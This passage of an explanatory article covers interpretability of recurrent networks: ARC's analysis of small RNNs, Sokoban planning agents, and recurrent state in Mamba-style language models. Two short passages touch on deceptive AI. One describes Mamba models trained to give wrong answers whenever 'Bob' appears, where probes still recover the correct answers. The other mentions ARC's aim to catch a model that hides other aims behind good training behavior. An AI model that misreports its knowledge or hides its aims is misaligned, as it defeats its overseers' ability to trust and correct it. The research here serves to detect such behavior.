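If the two numbers are x₁ and x₂, and x₁ is positive, the hidden vector is (x₁, 0) after the first step, and the second step has three possible outcomes.

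| Second number | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Below a x₁ | Neuron 2 | s(c x₁ − x₂), always positive |
| Between a x₁ and c x₁ | Both | (ra + sc) x₁ − (r + s) x₂ |
| Above c x₁ | Neuron 1 | r(a x₁ − x₂), always negative |

The first and last rows are always right, because a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. Mistakes are possible only in the middle row, which contains the line x₁ = x₂ where the answer should change. The network changes its answer exactly on that line if ra + sc = r + s. The weights a and c don't have to equal 1. If r = s, for example, a = 0.8 and c = 1.2 also work. Negative values of x₁ give three more regions of the same kind, with b and d in place of c and a, for six in all.

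In the trained network, the two coefficients in each middle region are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. This is enough to calculate the error rate. Without biases, doubling both numbers only doubles the scores, so the answer depends on the direction of the point (x₁, x₂) and not on its distance from zero. All directions are equally likely for Gaussian numbers. A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 tilts the network's boundary away from the correct line by about half that amount, or 1/4,096 of a radian. Two such slivers, out of a full turn of 2π radians, make up a fraction

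2 × (1/4,096) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2,048)

which is about 1 in 13,000. The error rate that ARC measured by running the network is very close to this.

### Four neurons and approximate symmetries

This proof requires checking every region, and the number of regions grows quickly. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, so a network with d neurons and n steps has at most 2^(dn) patterns of activity. This limit is 16 for the smallest network, 4,096 for the one with four neurons and about 10⁴⁸ for the one with sixteen. Most of these patterns can never occur (only six occur in the smallest network), but ARC expects the number of regions to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

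ARC used symmetries to reduce the work for the four-neuron network. The hand-built two-neuron network shows how a symmetry can help. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of its two neurons, which swaps the scores. So if the network is right in the three regions where x₁ is positive, it must also be right in the other three. A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so relying on one saves calculation but introduces some error.

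ARC estimated the four-neuron network's accuracy in two ways, which use different amounts of computation because they rely on different symmetries. ARC says it could roughly match the efficiency of random sampling this way. It is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the smallest one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network for lists of three numbers that is 99.99% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

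### A running maximum in the sixteen-neuron network

Checking regions is hopeless for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for variables instead. After rescaling the neurons, it noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. Writing n2 and n4 for their activations, and rounding their weights to the nearest whole number, we get

n2' = ReLU(n2 + n4)

n4' = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

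Let m = n2 + n4. Neither activation can be negative, so ReLU has no effect in the first line and n2' = m. For the second line, we can use the identity ReLU(x − m) = max(x, m) − m. Adding the two lines gives

m' = m + max(x, m) − m = max(x, m)

So m starts at 0, and each step replaces it with the new number if that number is larger. By induction, m is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. The list 0.5, 1.2, 0.7 gives the following values.

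| Number read | n2 | n4 | n2 + n4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Neuron 2 holds the record from before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised the record. A trace of neuron 4 would show a spike at each new record and zero at every other step, so on its own it would not look like part of a memory.

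At least in the rounded network, the running maximum meets every demand on a state variable except intervention, which ARC doesn't report trying.

### Maximums that leave one number out

Two more neurons, 6 and 7, depend mainly on neurons 2 and 4:

n6' = ReLU(n2 − x)

n7' = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)

Neuron 7 compares the new number with the running maximum. By the same identity as before, its value is the maximum including the new number, minus the new number. Neuron 6 compares the new number with n2, which doesn't yet include the previous number. Its value is therefore the maximum of all the numbers except the previous one, minus the new number.

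The variable m alone isn't enough to describe this part of the network, because moving some activity from neuron 2 to neuron 4 would leave m the same but change how neuron 6 responds. Neurons 2 and 4 therefore carry two state variables, the maximum including the latest number and the maximum excluding it.

Neuron 1 combines all four of the others:

n1' = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

To see what it computes, write y for the number before x. At this point n2 + n4 = m, n7 = m − y and n6 = L − y, where L is the maximum leaving out the number before y. The sum n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 is then

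m + (L − y) − (m − y) = L

so neuron 1 becomes max(L, x) − x. It leaves out the number two steps before the latest one. After 0.5, 1.2, 0.7, the network should have the following values.

| Neuron | Number left out | Maximum of the rest | Minus latest number (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

These quantities help because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Here, leaving out 1.2 lowers the maximum to 0.7, which gives the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest.

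ARC extended the pattern into a hand-built network that is 99% accurate and whose 22 neurons calculate all ten maximums of this kind for a list of ten numbers. Because each maximum also includes 0, the maximums can lead to a wrong answer when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive. This is true of 11 out of 1,024 lists, or about 1.1%, which is close to the network's error rate and may explain much of it.

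The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be an exact copy of this design. ARC has found no counterpart in the hand-built network for most of the trained neurons, and most of the 11 neurons outside this group have many strong connections.

ARC has also not dealt with the errors from rounding the weights, which matter more for neurons that depend on several others. These errors can build up over time. For example, if the weight from neuron 2 to itself were 0.98 instead of 1, a stored maximum of 1.5 would shrink to about 1.25 after nine steps, and the network would then treat a 1.3 as a new maximum.

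### What readers found

ARC's post invited others to try, and two readers described their attempts in the comments. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 by regression. The reader found that the total signal each one receives from the recurrent weights is approximately

a(δ) M + b(δ) max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest and δ is the number of steps since the largest appeared. The coefficients a and b depend on the neuron and on δ. The fit had an R² of 0.992, though it was closer to 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

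A formula with separate coefficients for each value of δ is quite flexible, so a high R² isn't surprising in itself. But ARC's derivation predicts such a formula for three of the four neurons. A maximum that leaves out one number equals M, unless the missing number is the largest, in which case it equals S (or 0 if S is negative). The signal to neuron 7 should therefore always be M. The signal to neuron 6 should be S when δ is 0 and M otherwise, and the signal to neuron 1 should be S when δ is 1 and M otherwise. So in the rounded network, a and b are always 0 or 1. Comparing the fitted coefficients with these values would be a stronger test than R².

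M, S and δ can't be the network's only state variables if it does the task properly, because locating the second-largest number also requires keeping track of when S appeared. The reader said that how the network does this was still unexplained, along with most of the other neurons, and had only partly worked out how the weights produce the regression formula.

The other reader, Martin Keane, used the simplified inputs described earlier. With all but the two largest numbers in each list set to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Its usual 4.7% error rate must therefore depend on the other eight numbers, even though those numbers don't affect the correct answer. Removing almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy, so an account of only five neurons leaves out much of what the network needs.

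Keane sorted most of the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons". He also found that the network represents its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. If the largest number comes after the second-largest, it switches all the comparators off. If the largest number comes first, a different set of comparators switches off for each gap between the two numbers.

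ARC's equations explain some of this. Suppose the largest number is followed by the second-largest and every other number is zero. Just after the second-largest arrives, neuron 6 is off if the gap is one step and neuron 1 is off if the gap is two steps, because in each case the neuron's equation leaves out the largest number. With any longer gap, both are on. If the largest number comes second, it exceeds everything before it, so neurons 1, 6 and 7 are all off. Keane found these patterns by watching the network run, and ARC's rounded weights predict them for these three neurons.

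Keane's later comments suggest how the network keeps track of position, which the regression left out. The hidden vector follows a spiral over the steps, so the vector's angle tracks elapsed time, and the readout turns that angle into scores for the ten positions. The main spiral has the same shape whichever of the two numbers comes first.

The network must still tell the two positions apart, because in one order the earlier position is correct and in the other the later one is. According to Keane, the final hidden vectors for the two orders differ by

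f(position of largest) − f(position of second-largest)

where f assigns a vector to each position. Exchanging the two positions reverses the sign of this difference. Its effect is to lower the score of the position holding the largest number and raise the score of the other. The difference is about a quarter as large as the main spiral and follows an approximate spiral of its own in nearly the same plane. Its strongest direction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the main spiral's second-strongest, and its second-strongest has a similarity of 0.67 with the main spiral's strongest. Yet the two spirals have a correlation of only 0.04 when compared position by position, so they carry different information.

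### Deducing a correlation from the weights

Jacob Hilton, who wrote ARC's post, replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, and asked whether the argument could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy. Hilton said Keane would have to "deduce correlations from the weights, rather than just observe them empirically".

Neuron 4 shows the difference. Suppose we want to know how often it is on after three numbers. We could run the network on 1,000 random lists and count, and our answer would typically be off by about 0.014. Or we could reason from the derivation. Neuron 4 is on when the third number is a new record and positive. The third number is the largest of the three with probability 1/3, the largest of the three is positive with probability 7/8, and these events are independent. The answer is

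1/3 × 7/8 = 7/24

or about 0.292, apart from the error in rounding the weights. We didn't run the network at all. Keane's figures for the spirals, by contrast, came from measuring the network's activity. They describe what it does on those runs, but a correlation of 0.04 is itself a fact about the trained weights that still needs an explanation.

Keane's next attempt went further in this direction. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on, and Keane found that the sequence of active neurons is quite stable after a large input. For a known sequence, each step with zero input simplifies to

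h' = D W h

where D keeps the active neurons and sets the others to zero. Multiplying these steps together gives a single table, Φ, that takes the hidden vector just after the second of the two numbers to the end of the list. Neurons 2 and 4 are a simple example. Once the largest number has passed, neuron 2 is on and neuron 4 is off, so the steps reduce to n2' = n2 + n4 and n4' = 0. Repeating them any number of times leaves the maximum in neuron 2.

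There is a different Φ for each pair of positions. Keane compared these tables for the two orders.

| | Largest number first | Largest number second |
|---|---|---|
| Size of Φ's largest eigenvalue | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Variation in scores explained | 94–98% by three directions | 87–93% by one direction |

When the largest number comes first, the remaining steps roughly preserve or shrink the main direction of activity, but when the largest number comes second, they amplify the main direction. In the second case, a single direction accounts for most of the differences in the scores. These results support Keane's earlier finding that the network represents its answer in two ways.

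However, the analysis applies to lists in which eight of the ten numbers are zero, and the network makes no mistakes on those. Predicting the 95.3% would also require working out how the other eight numbers change which neurons are active and how often this leads to a wrong answer. Keane was unsure whether this work answered Hilton's request.

### Error against computation

Hilton asked for a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights without averaging over sampled inputs. Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, before doing any analysis, we might predict that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10% of the time. ARC uses two standards to decide when an estimate is good enough.

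The more practical one compares the estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is A, running it on N random lists gives an estimate with a mean squared error of

A(1 − A) / N

Estimating the 16-neuron network's accuracy from 100 lists gives a typical error of about 2.1 percentage points, and using 10,000 lists reduces it to about 0.2. Each list takes roughly 2,900 multiplications, so 100 lists take about 290,000. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same number of multiplications should therefore come within about two points of the true accuracy to do as well as testing on lists.

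Any single estimate could be close by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy noticeably, repeating the estimate for many noisy versions, and averaging the squared errors. Averaging over separately trained networks would be better but would take more compute. AlgZoo includes five more networks of the same size for testing a method.

The smallest network passes easily: a handful of operations estimated its accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, a precision that sampling would need tens of thousands of samples to reach. For the 16-neuron network, ARC has not turned what it knows into an adequate estimate, and it says that matching sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

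ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given suitable advice about the network, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. The summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that is directly linked to practical value.

### Surprise accounting

The second standard, surprise accounting, is stricter. It measures, in bits, how much coincidence remains in an explanation. A result that had a probability of 1/2ᵏ adds k bits. The total includes every surprising result found while making the estimate, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy afterwards. ARC's count for the two-neuron network follows.

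| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of 10 weights and whether 4 recurrent weights are above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the six regions | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |
| Remaining surprise about the accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

Rescaling and deduction add nothing to the count because they would work the same way whatever the result. The count could probably be slightly lower, because some checks are repeated. For instance, in the region where only neuron 2 is active, the coefficients are sc and s, so comparing them is the same as checking whether c is above 1, which the second row already includes. Removing all four repeats would give about 36 bits.

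ARC says it fully understands a network when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to choose it. Roughly, if one in 2ᵏ random networks would do as well as the trained one, training supplied k bits. A higher total means the explanation relies on coincidences that training didn't need to produce.

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation in the smallest network, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions nearly equal, but it did not measure this. The only firm limit ARC gives is the total number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 for ten weights stored at 32 bits each.

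Under surprise accounting, checking every region also doesn't count as understanding a larger network, because each check adds to the total and the regions soon far outnumber the bits in the weights. The 16-neuron network's weights take up only 13,824 bits at the same precision. A full explanation would have to cover many regions at once, as the running-maximum proof does for one part of the network.

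### Whether the standard is too strict

One reason to require an accuracy estimate is that it exposes gaps in the explanation. The regression formula fits with an R² of 0.992, but we can't tell from this whether the remaining error is harmless or causes most of the network's mistakes. An accuracy estimate will be wrong unless it accounts in some form for the unexplained neurons and the rounding errors.

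ARC also argues that interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand those models completely should expect to understand the AlgZoo networks first.

ARC's practical motive is to predict rare behavior. N samples are nearly useless for predicting an event much rarer than one in N. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) adds that good estimates for the most advanced AI models should make it possible to catch a model that behaves well on every training input while hiding other aims. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) argues that complete explanations probably exist, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising computational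 result they have studied. But he gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding an explanation is about as easy as finding the behavior by training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

Nobody can yet derive the figure of 95.3%, but partial understanding can be enough to identify state variables. The proof that neurons 2 and 4 hold the running maximum doesn't depend on what the other neurons do, provided their influence on this pair is negligible. The proof also correctly predicted which comparators switch off, and led to a hand-built network that makes far fewer mistakes than the trained one.

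An accuracy estimate might not identify the variables. ARC wants an algorithm that produces estimates automatically, and calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". Such an algorithm could track the probabilities of thousands of combinations of activations without interpreting any of them. ARC accepts that partial success could be useful in practice, and Christiano considers less ambitious interpretability important for detecting problems in AI systems.

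### Progress on the challenge

ARC's post ended with a challenge to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on the 16-neuron network. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have met the challenge. ARC wrote in its June announcement of a related contest that designing good methods of this kind for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models".

ARC has had more success with networks that haven't been trained. In its May study, it estimated the average output of feedforward networks with random weights on Gaussian inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its best methods beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same error. The methods approximate the distribution of activations layer by layer, treating it as roughly Gaussian and correcting for small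 departures.

Training can make particular departures from a Gaussian distribution large, which is why ARC says its methods don't yet extend to trained networks. In the rounded 16-neuron network, for example, neuron 4 is exactly zero after about 90% of ten-number lists, so its values are far from Gaussian. ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice about which departures to track and to update that advice after each training step.

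The contest also uses random feedforward networks. Its first main phase increased their depth from 8 layers to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). *predicting a network without running*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, reports that carefully chosen samples did better in this phase than formulas alone. In jamesrahenry's own tests, formulas lost their advantage beyond about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, but kept it beyond 48 layers in networks 1,024 neurons wide. The AlgZoo network is only 16 neurons wide and applies its recurrent weights at each of ten steps, so success on wide random networks is weak evidence that a method would work on it.

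*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) tested a language model called Astra on recurrent networks of about 20 units, each network containing six counters. Astra had to work out exactly how many steps each of four outputs takes to repeat. The answer could exceed 10¹³, but Astra was allowed only one run, which would have shown 1,024 steps. It solved all 20 cases by modular arithmetic, without running any of the networks. For example, if an output depends on counters that repeat every 7, 11 and 13 steps, it must repeat within 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 steps.

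AI systems can therefore deduce the exact long-run behavior of some recurrent networks about as large as ARC's, because the counters' cycles combine by simple arithmetic. For the 16-neuron network, someone would first have to find similarly exact rules for the 11 neurons that ARC left unexplained, or a way to estimate their combined effect without them.

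## State variables in larger recurrent networks

ARC knew what a correct algorithm would look like before it examined its 432-parameter network, because locating the second-largest number takes only a few lines of code. Researchers studying networks with millions or billions of parameters usually don't know the algorithm, and they have too many weights to read one by one. They can still use probes and interventions, which need only a proposed variable and a way to check it. Deriving how the network updates that variable from the weights is much harder. One of the most detailed attempts examines a 1.29-million-parameter network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

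### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network using a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each, and every channel holds an output value and a cell value for each square of the board. On a 10 × 10 board, the network therefore carries 3 × 32 × 2 × 100 = 19,200 numbers from one step to the next.

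The layers update each square by combining the values in the surrounding 3 × 3 patch, using small tables of weights called kernels that are the same everywhere on the board. The network also receives a summary of the whole board from the previous update. It runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

During training, the network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. No part of its design searches ahead or predicts the result of a move, so it could only learn to plan through training.

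### Reading the planned moves

If the network stores a plan, its hidden vector should predict what the agent (the player it controls) will do much later. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define two variables for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each variable can also take the value "never". The researchers found the correct values by letting the agent finish the level, so they didn't need to know how it chose its moves.

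Their linear probes read only the 32 cell values that one layer holds for one square. With five possible answers, a probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few for it to work out a route by itself. These probes did far better than ones that read the board directly. Giving the cell-value probes the surrounding 3 × 3 patch hardly helped, so the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own network. The probes' F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, were 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions.

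### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these variables, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

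| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much more often than the random vectors, and the agent followed the new plan to the end of the level. The random vectors sometimes worked, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it.

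Taufeeque and colleagues got a different result for the agent's own movements. In ordinary game positions, they made the smallest change to the hidden vector that would give the desired probe output. Changing a box direction produced the intended move 43.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for an agent direction. The success rates rose to 77.8% and 20.7% when they counted a trial as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. They added this measure because interventions tended to fail when the new direction would obviously make the level impossible.

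The type of level probably explains much of the disagreement. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where the agent had two equally good routes to a box, changing the agent directions did control which route it took. When the choice was between two routes for the box, only changing the box directions controlled the route. The planned agent moves seem to matter mainly when the planned box moves leave the agent's next move open.

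The network can also replace an imposed plan. On an almost empty level, the agent followed an imposed box route for the four steps of the intervention, then switched to a simpler route. This should happen if the network keeps revising its plan, so the temporary effect isn't evidence against the variable.

### Extra thinking steps

A thinking step lets the network update its hidden vector while the agent stands still. Six thinking steps at the start let Taufeeque and colleagues' network solve an extra 4.7% of levels. Over 15 extra ticks, the plan that the probes decoded from Bush and colleagues' network became better at predicting the agent's later moves.

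In many cases, the extra thinking steps must have helped the network find a better solution, rather than simply preventing a bad early move. On the levels that it solved only with six thinking steps, the network placed its first box after step six on average when run without them.

The agent sometimes gains thinking time by walking in a circle, even though it loses points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of cases. Yet a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The network may therefore have no variable for pacing, although the behavior looks deliberate.

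The network can also continue a plan between moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared a two-layer Sokoban agent with a four-layer one. The two-layer agent's plans were less complete at first but caught up within a few moves.

### Channels that store paths and kernels that extend them

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read this network's plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that store parts of a path. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. Some channels store moves that are due soon and others store later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions.

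To test these labels, the researchers erased what the channels carried over from the previous step but let them respond to the current board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of trials, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe. For agent channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

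Once they knew where the plan was, they could read part of its update from the kernels. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and a target is on square 5, so the box must move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In an idealised version of the network, the input turns on the "right" channel at square 1, because of the box, and at square 4, because of the target. A forward kernel copies this activity one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. One update therefore fills in squares 2 and 3, completing the path.

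The forward kernel would also activate square 5, where the box should stop, but negative signals from the target cancel this. Walls also produce negative signals. If a path leads to an obstacle, the same kernels carry the negative values back along the path and erase it. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, and some make different directions on the same square inhibit each other, so that the strongest suppresses the rest.

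The evidence for these parts varies.

| Part of the account | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Path channels store the plan | Erasing and changing the channels |
| Directions compete | Removing the kernels between two directions left both plans active on a purpose-built level |
| Kernels extend paths | Their weights; making them 1.4 times as strong let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level |
| Paths start at boxes and targets | The weights from the input |
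| Negative signals stop paths | Measured contributions to a channel |
| Negative values erase failed paths | The weights and an example |

The first two parts therefore have the most direct causal support. Strengthening the extension kernels is also an intervention, but it changes many paths at once and doesn't test each step of the explanation. The extension kernels and the competition between directions also appeared in four other separately trained networks.

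They describe their account as partial. They could not label 21 of the channels, and their pictures of the kernels average over the LSTM's gates. The pictures show which way activity spreads but not the exact value a channel will have at the next tick.

### The state of a recurrent language model

Recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV have many layers, each with its own recurrent state. For each token (a word or part of a word), a separate list of numbers called the residual stream passes through the layers. Only the recurrent states carry information forward to the next token, so together they make up the model's hidden vector. In Mamba, these states include a short record of recent inputs as well as the main memory.

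In many of these models, each layer's memory is a table, or several tables, instead of a list. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, give the update for Mamba-2, which we can write as

M' = a M + k vᵀ

with output M'ᵀ q. The model calculates the decay a, the key k, the value v and the query q from the current input. It stores v under k, and a later query similar to k retrieves v.

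Suppose the keys for Alice and Bob are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each value is a single number. Storing 3 for Alice gives the memory (3, 0). If the decay at the next token is 0.9, storing 5 for Bob gives (2.7, 5). The query (1, 0) then retrieves 2.7, which is 90% of Alice's value. Because the decay depends on the input, the model can keep some information for a long time and quickly discard the rest.

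Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, corrects old values instead of only adding new ones. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) describes its rule, which retrieves the value stored under a key and adds a fraction of the difference between the new value and the stored one. If Alice's value is 3 and the model then writes 4 under the same key with no decay, the Mamba-2 rule gives 7, while Gated DeltaNet gives 4 if it makes the full correction.

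These equations describe how the memory changes, but not what the keys and values mean. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied Mamba models trained to recall pairs of symbols. The models' memories had no visible pattern until the analysis converted them into tables with a row and a column for each symbol. These tables closely matched the pairs the models had read.

### Methods borrowed from transformers

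Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three existing methods on Mamba and RWKV.

They first steered the models by adding the average difference between activations for examples with and without some behavior. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. Steering had little effect on some behaviors, such as flattery. It also worked through the recurrent state. When they added the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" to the state of an RWKV model, it responded to an English request with a story in French.

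They also read predictions from the middle of the models by training a linear map for each layer to convert the residual stream into the model's final next-token prediction. As in transformers, these early predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

The third experiment tested whether probes could recover knowledge that a model was trained to misreport. The researchers trained versions of Mamba to answer questions incorrectly when the name "Bob" appeared and correctly when "Alice" appeared. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.75 for the same kind of probe in a similar transformer. The model's activations therefore still contained information about the correct answers.

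The early predictions and the probes in these experiments used the residual stream, so they don't show what the recurrent state stores. Only the state-steering experiments changed the recurrent state directly.

### Reading and editing the recurrent state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, translated recurrent states into words by measuring how small changes in a state affect the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. They tested this method on problems with a known intermediate step. For multi-step questions, their score for finding the intermediate concept in Mamba-2 was 0.557 from the state, 0.475 from the residual stream and 0.679 from both. Scrambling the state reduced the combined score to 0.431.

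One question was what the US state containing the Space Needle borders to the north. "Seattle" was the top word in one layer's recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 words and later returned. Other concepts behaved differently, so the recurrent state doesn't always preserve the intermediate step.

When Wang and Reid edited these concepts by changing both the state and the residual stream of Mamba-2, the new concept's name was among the model's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. Getting the models to answer questions using the new concept was much harder. For example, after a change from Einstein to Newton, a question about the person's first name should produce "Isaac", but the models often produced the edited concept itself. Their best reported result for this method was 16 correct answers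 in 90 trials, from editing only the state of a Mamba-3 model. Changing the residual stream as well reduced this to zero. So a model naming the new concept is weak evidence that the edit changed the variable the model uses for reasoning.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Many recent models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which keep a separate record of each earlier token. Researchers can swap either the recurrent state or the attention records between runs to find out what each contributes.

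In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested two hybrid language models on pairs of texts. Each text contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. The researchers combined the attention memory from one text with the recurrent state from the other, then asked for a dictionary entry. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the entry from the first text and was in the language specified in the second.

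The models could not retrieve any exact entries when given only the recurrent state from a text. With only the attention memory, they could name the requested language but did not use it. The swap is stronger evidence because both of its memories come from ordinary runs, while removing a memory puts the model in an unusual situation.

Recurrent layers can control which fact a model looks up. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model a dictionary and asked for one entry. They ran two prompts with different questions up to the second-to-last token and copied the recurrent state of three neighbouring layers from one run to the other. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the prompt that supplied the state. Copying the states of either of two other groups of layers had no effect.

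Zeng and colleagues' result is consistent with that of Afendulev and colleagues, who copied the state before the model had read the question. Zeng and colleagues copied it afterwards, when it could contain the name of the requested entry. The state determines which entry to look up, and the attention layers find it.

Removing the recurrent part of the same three layers left accuracy at 100% because later layers could compensate, so ablation alone would not have revealed their role. In a model with 27 billion parameters, swapping the outputs of any single group of layers did not redirect the answer, but swapping those of several groups together did in 98% of cases. A variable may therefore be harder to locate in a larger model because several parts carry it.

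In some hybrids, the recurrent memory can also supply a fact. Kale and colleagues used stories in which, for example, the ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. They replaced the memories of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with memories from a story where Alice and Bob had swapped places. Four of the seven hybrids tested then became more likely to answer "kitchen" when asked where the ball was. In Nemotron-H, the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" rose by a factor of 2.7, while swapping two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06.

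The effect rarely changed the model's first choice. If "garden" was 20 times as likely as "kitchen", a factor of 2.7 would still leave it about 7 times as likely. But in a further test, the answer depended on the person's name rather than the fact's position in the list, as we would expect from a memory that stores values under keys. The effect disappeared in Nemotron-H when numbers replaced the places, so the models don't use this route for every kind of fact.

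### How the evidence compares with small networks

Interventions on these models are often as convincing as those on small networks, and the proposed variables clearly affect behavior. Bush and colleagues predicted an agent's route through a whole level, and Zeng and colleagues predicted which of eight entries a model would return.

The updating requirement is harder to meet. For parity or a running maximum, we can calculate the variable's next value from its current value and the input. For the Sokoban plan, we know roughly how a path grows, but not how to calculate the whole plan at the next tick. For the language models, we know the equation for the memory, but its keys, values and decay depend on the layers below, so a complete rule would also have to specify how those layers produce them.

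It is also hard to know whether an explanation has found all the relevant parts. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) examines parts of Mamba-2 that respond strongly to line breaks and the start of a text. Removing the parts that a probe selected had an effect, but removing an almost completely different set had an equal or larger effect.

The language studies mostly use artificial tasks in which the researchers already know the intermediate variable. This makes the tests precise, but it doesn't reveal variables that nobody thought to look for. The Sokoban work depends less on guessing the variables in advance because the researchers inspected every channel and reported how many they couldn't explain. They could also predict the plan at the next tick using only the path channels and simplified kernels. Comparing that prediction with the real network's plan would show how much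 of the update is still unexplained.
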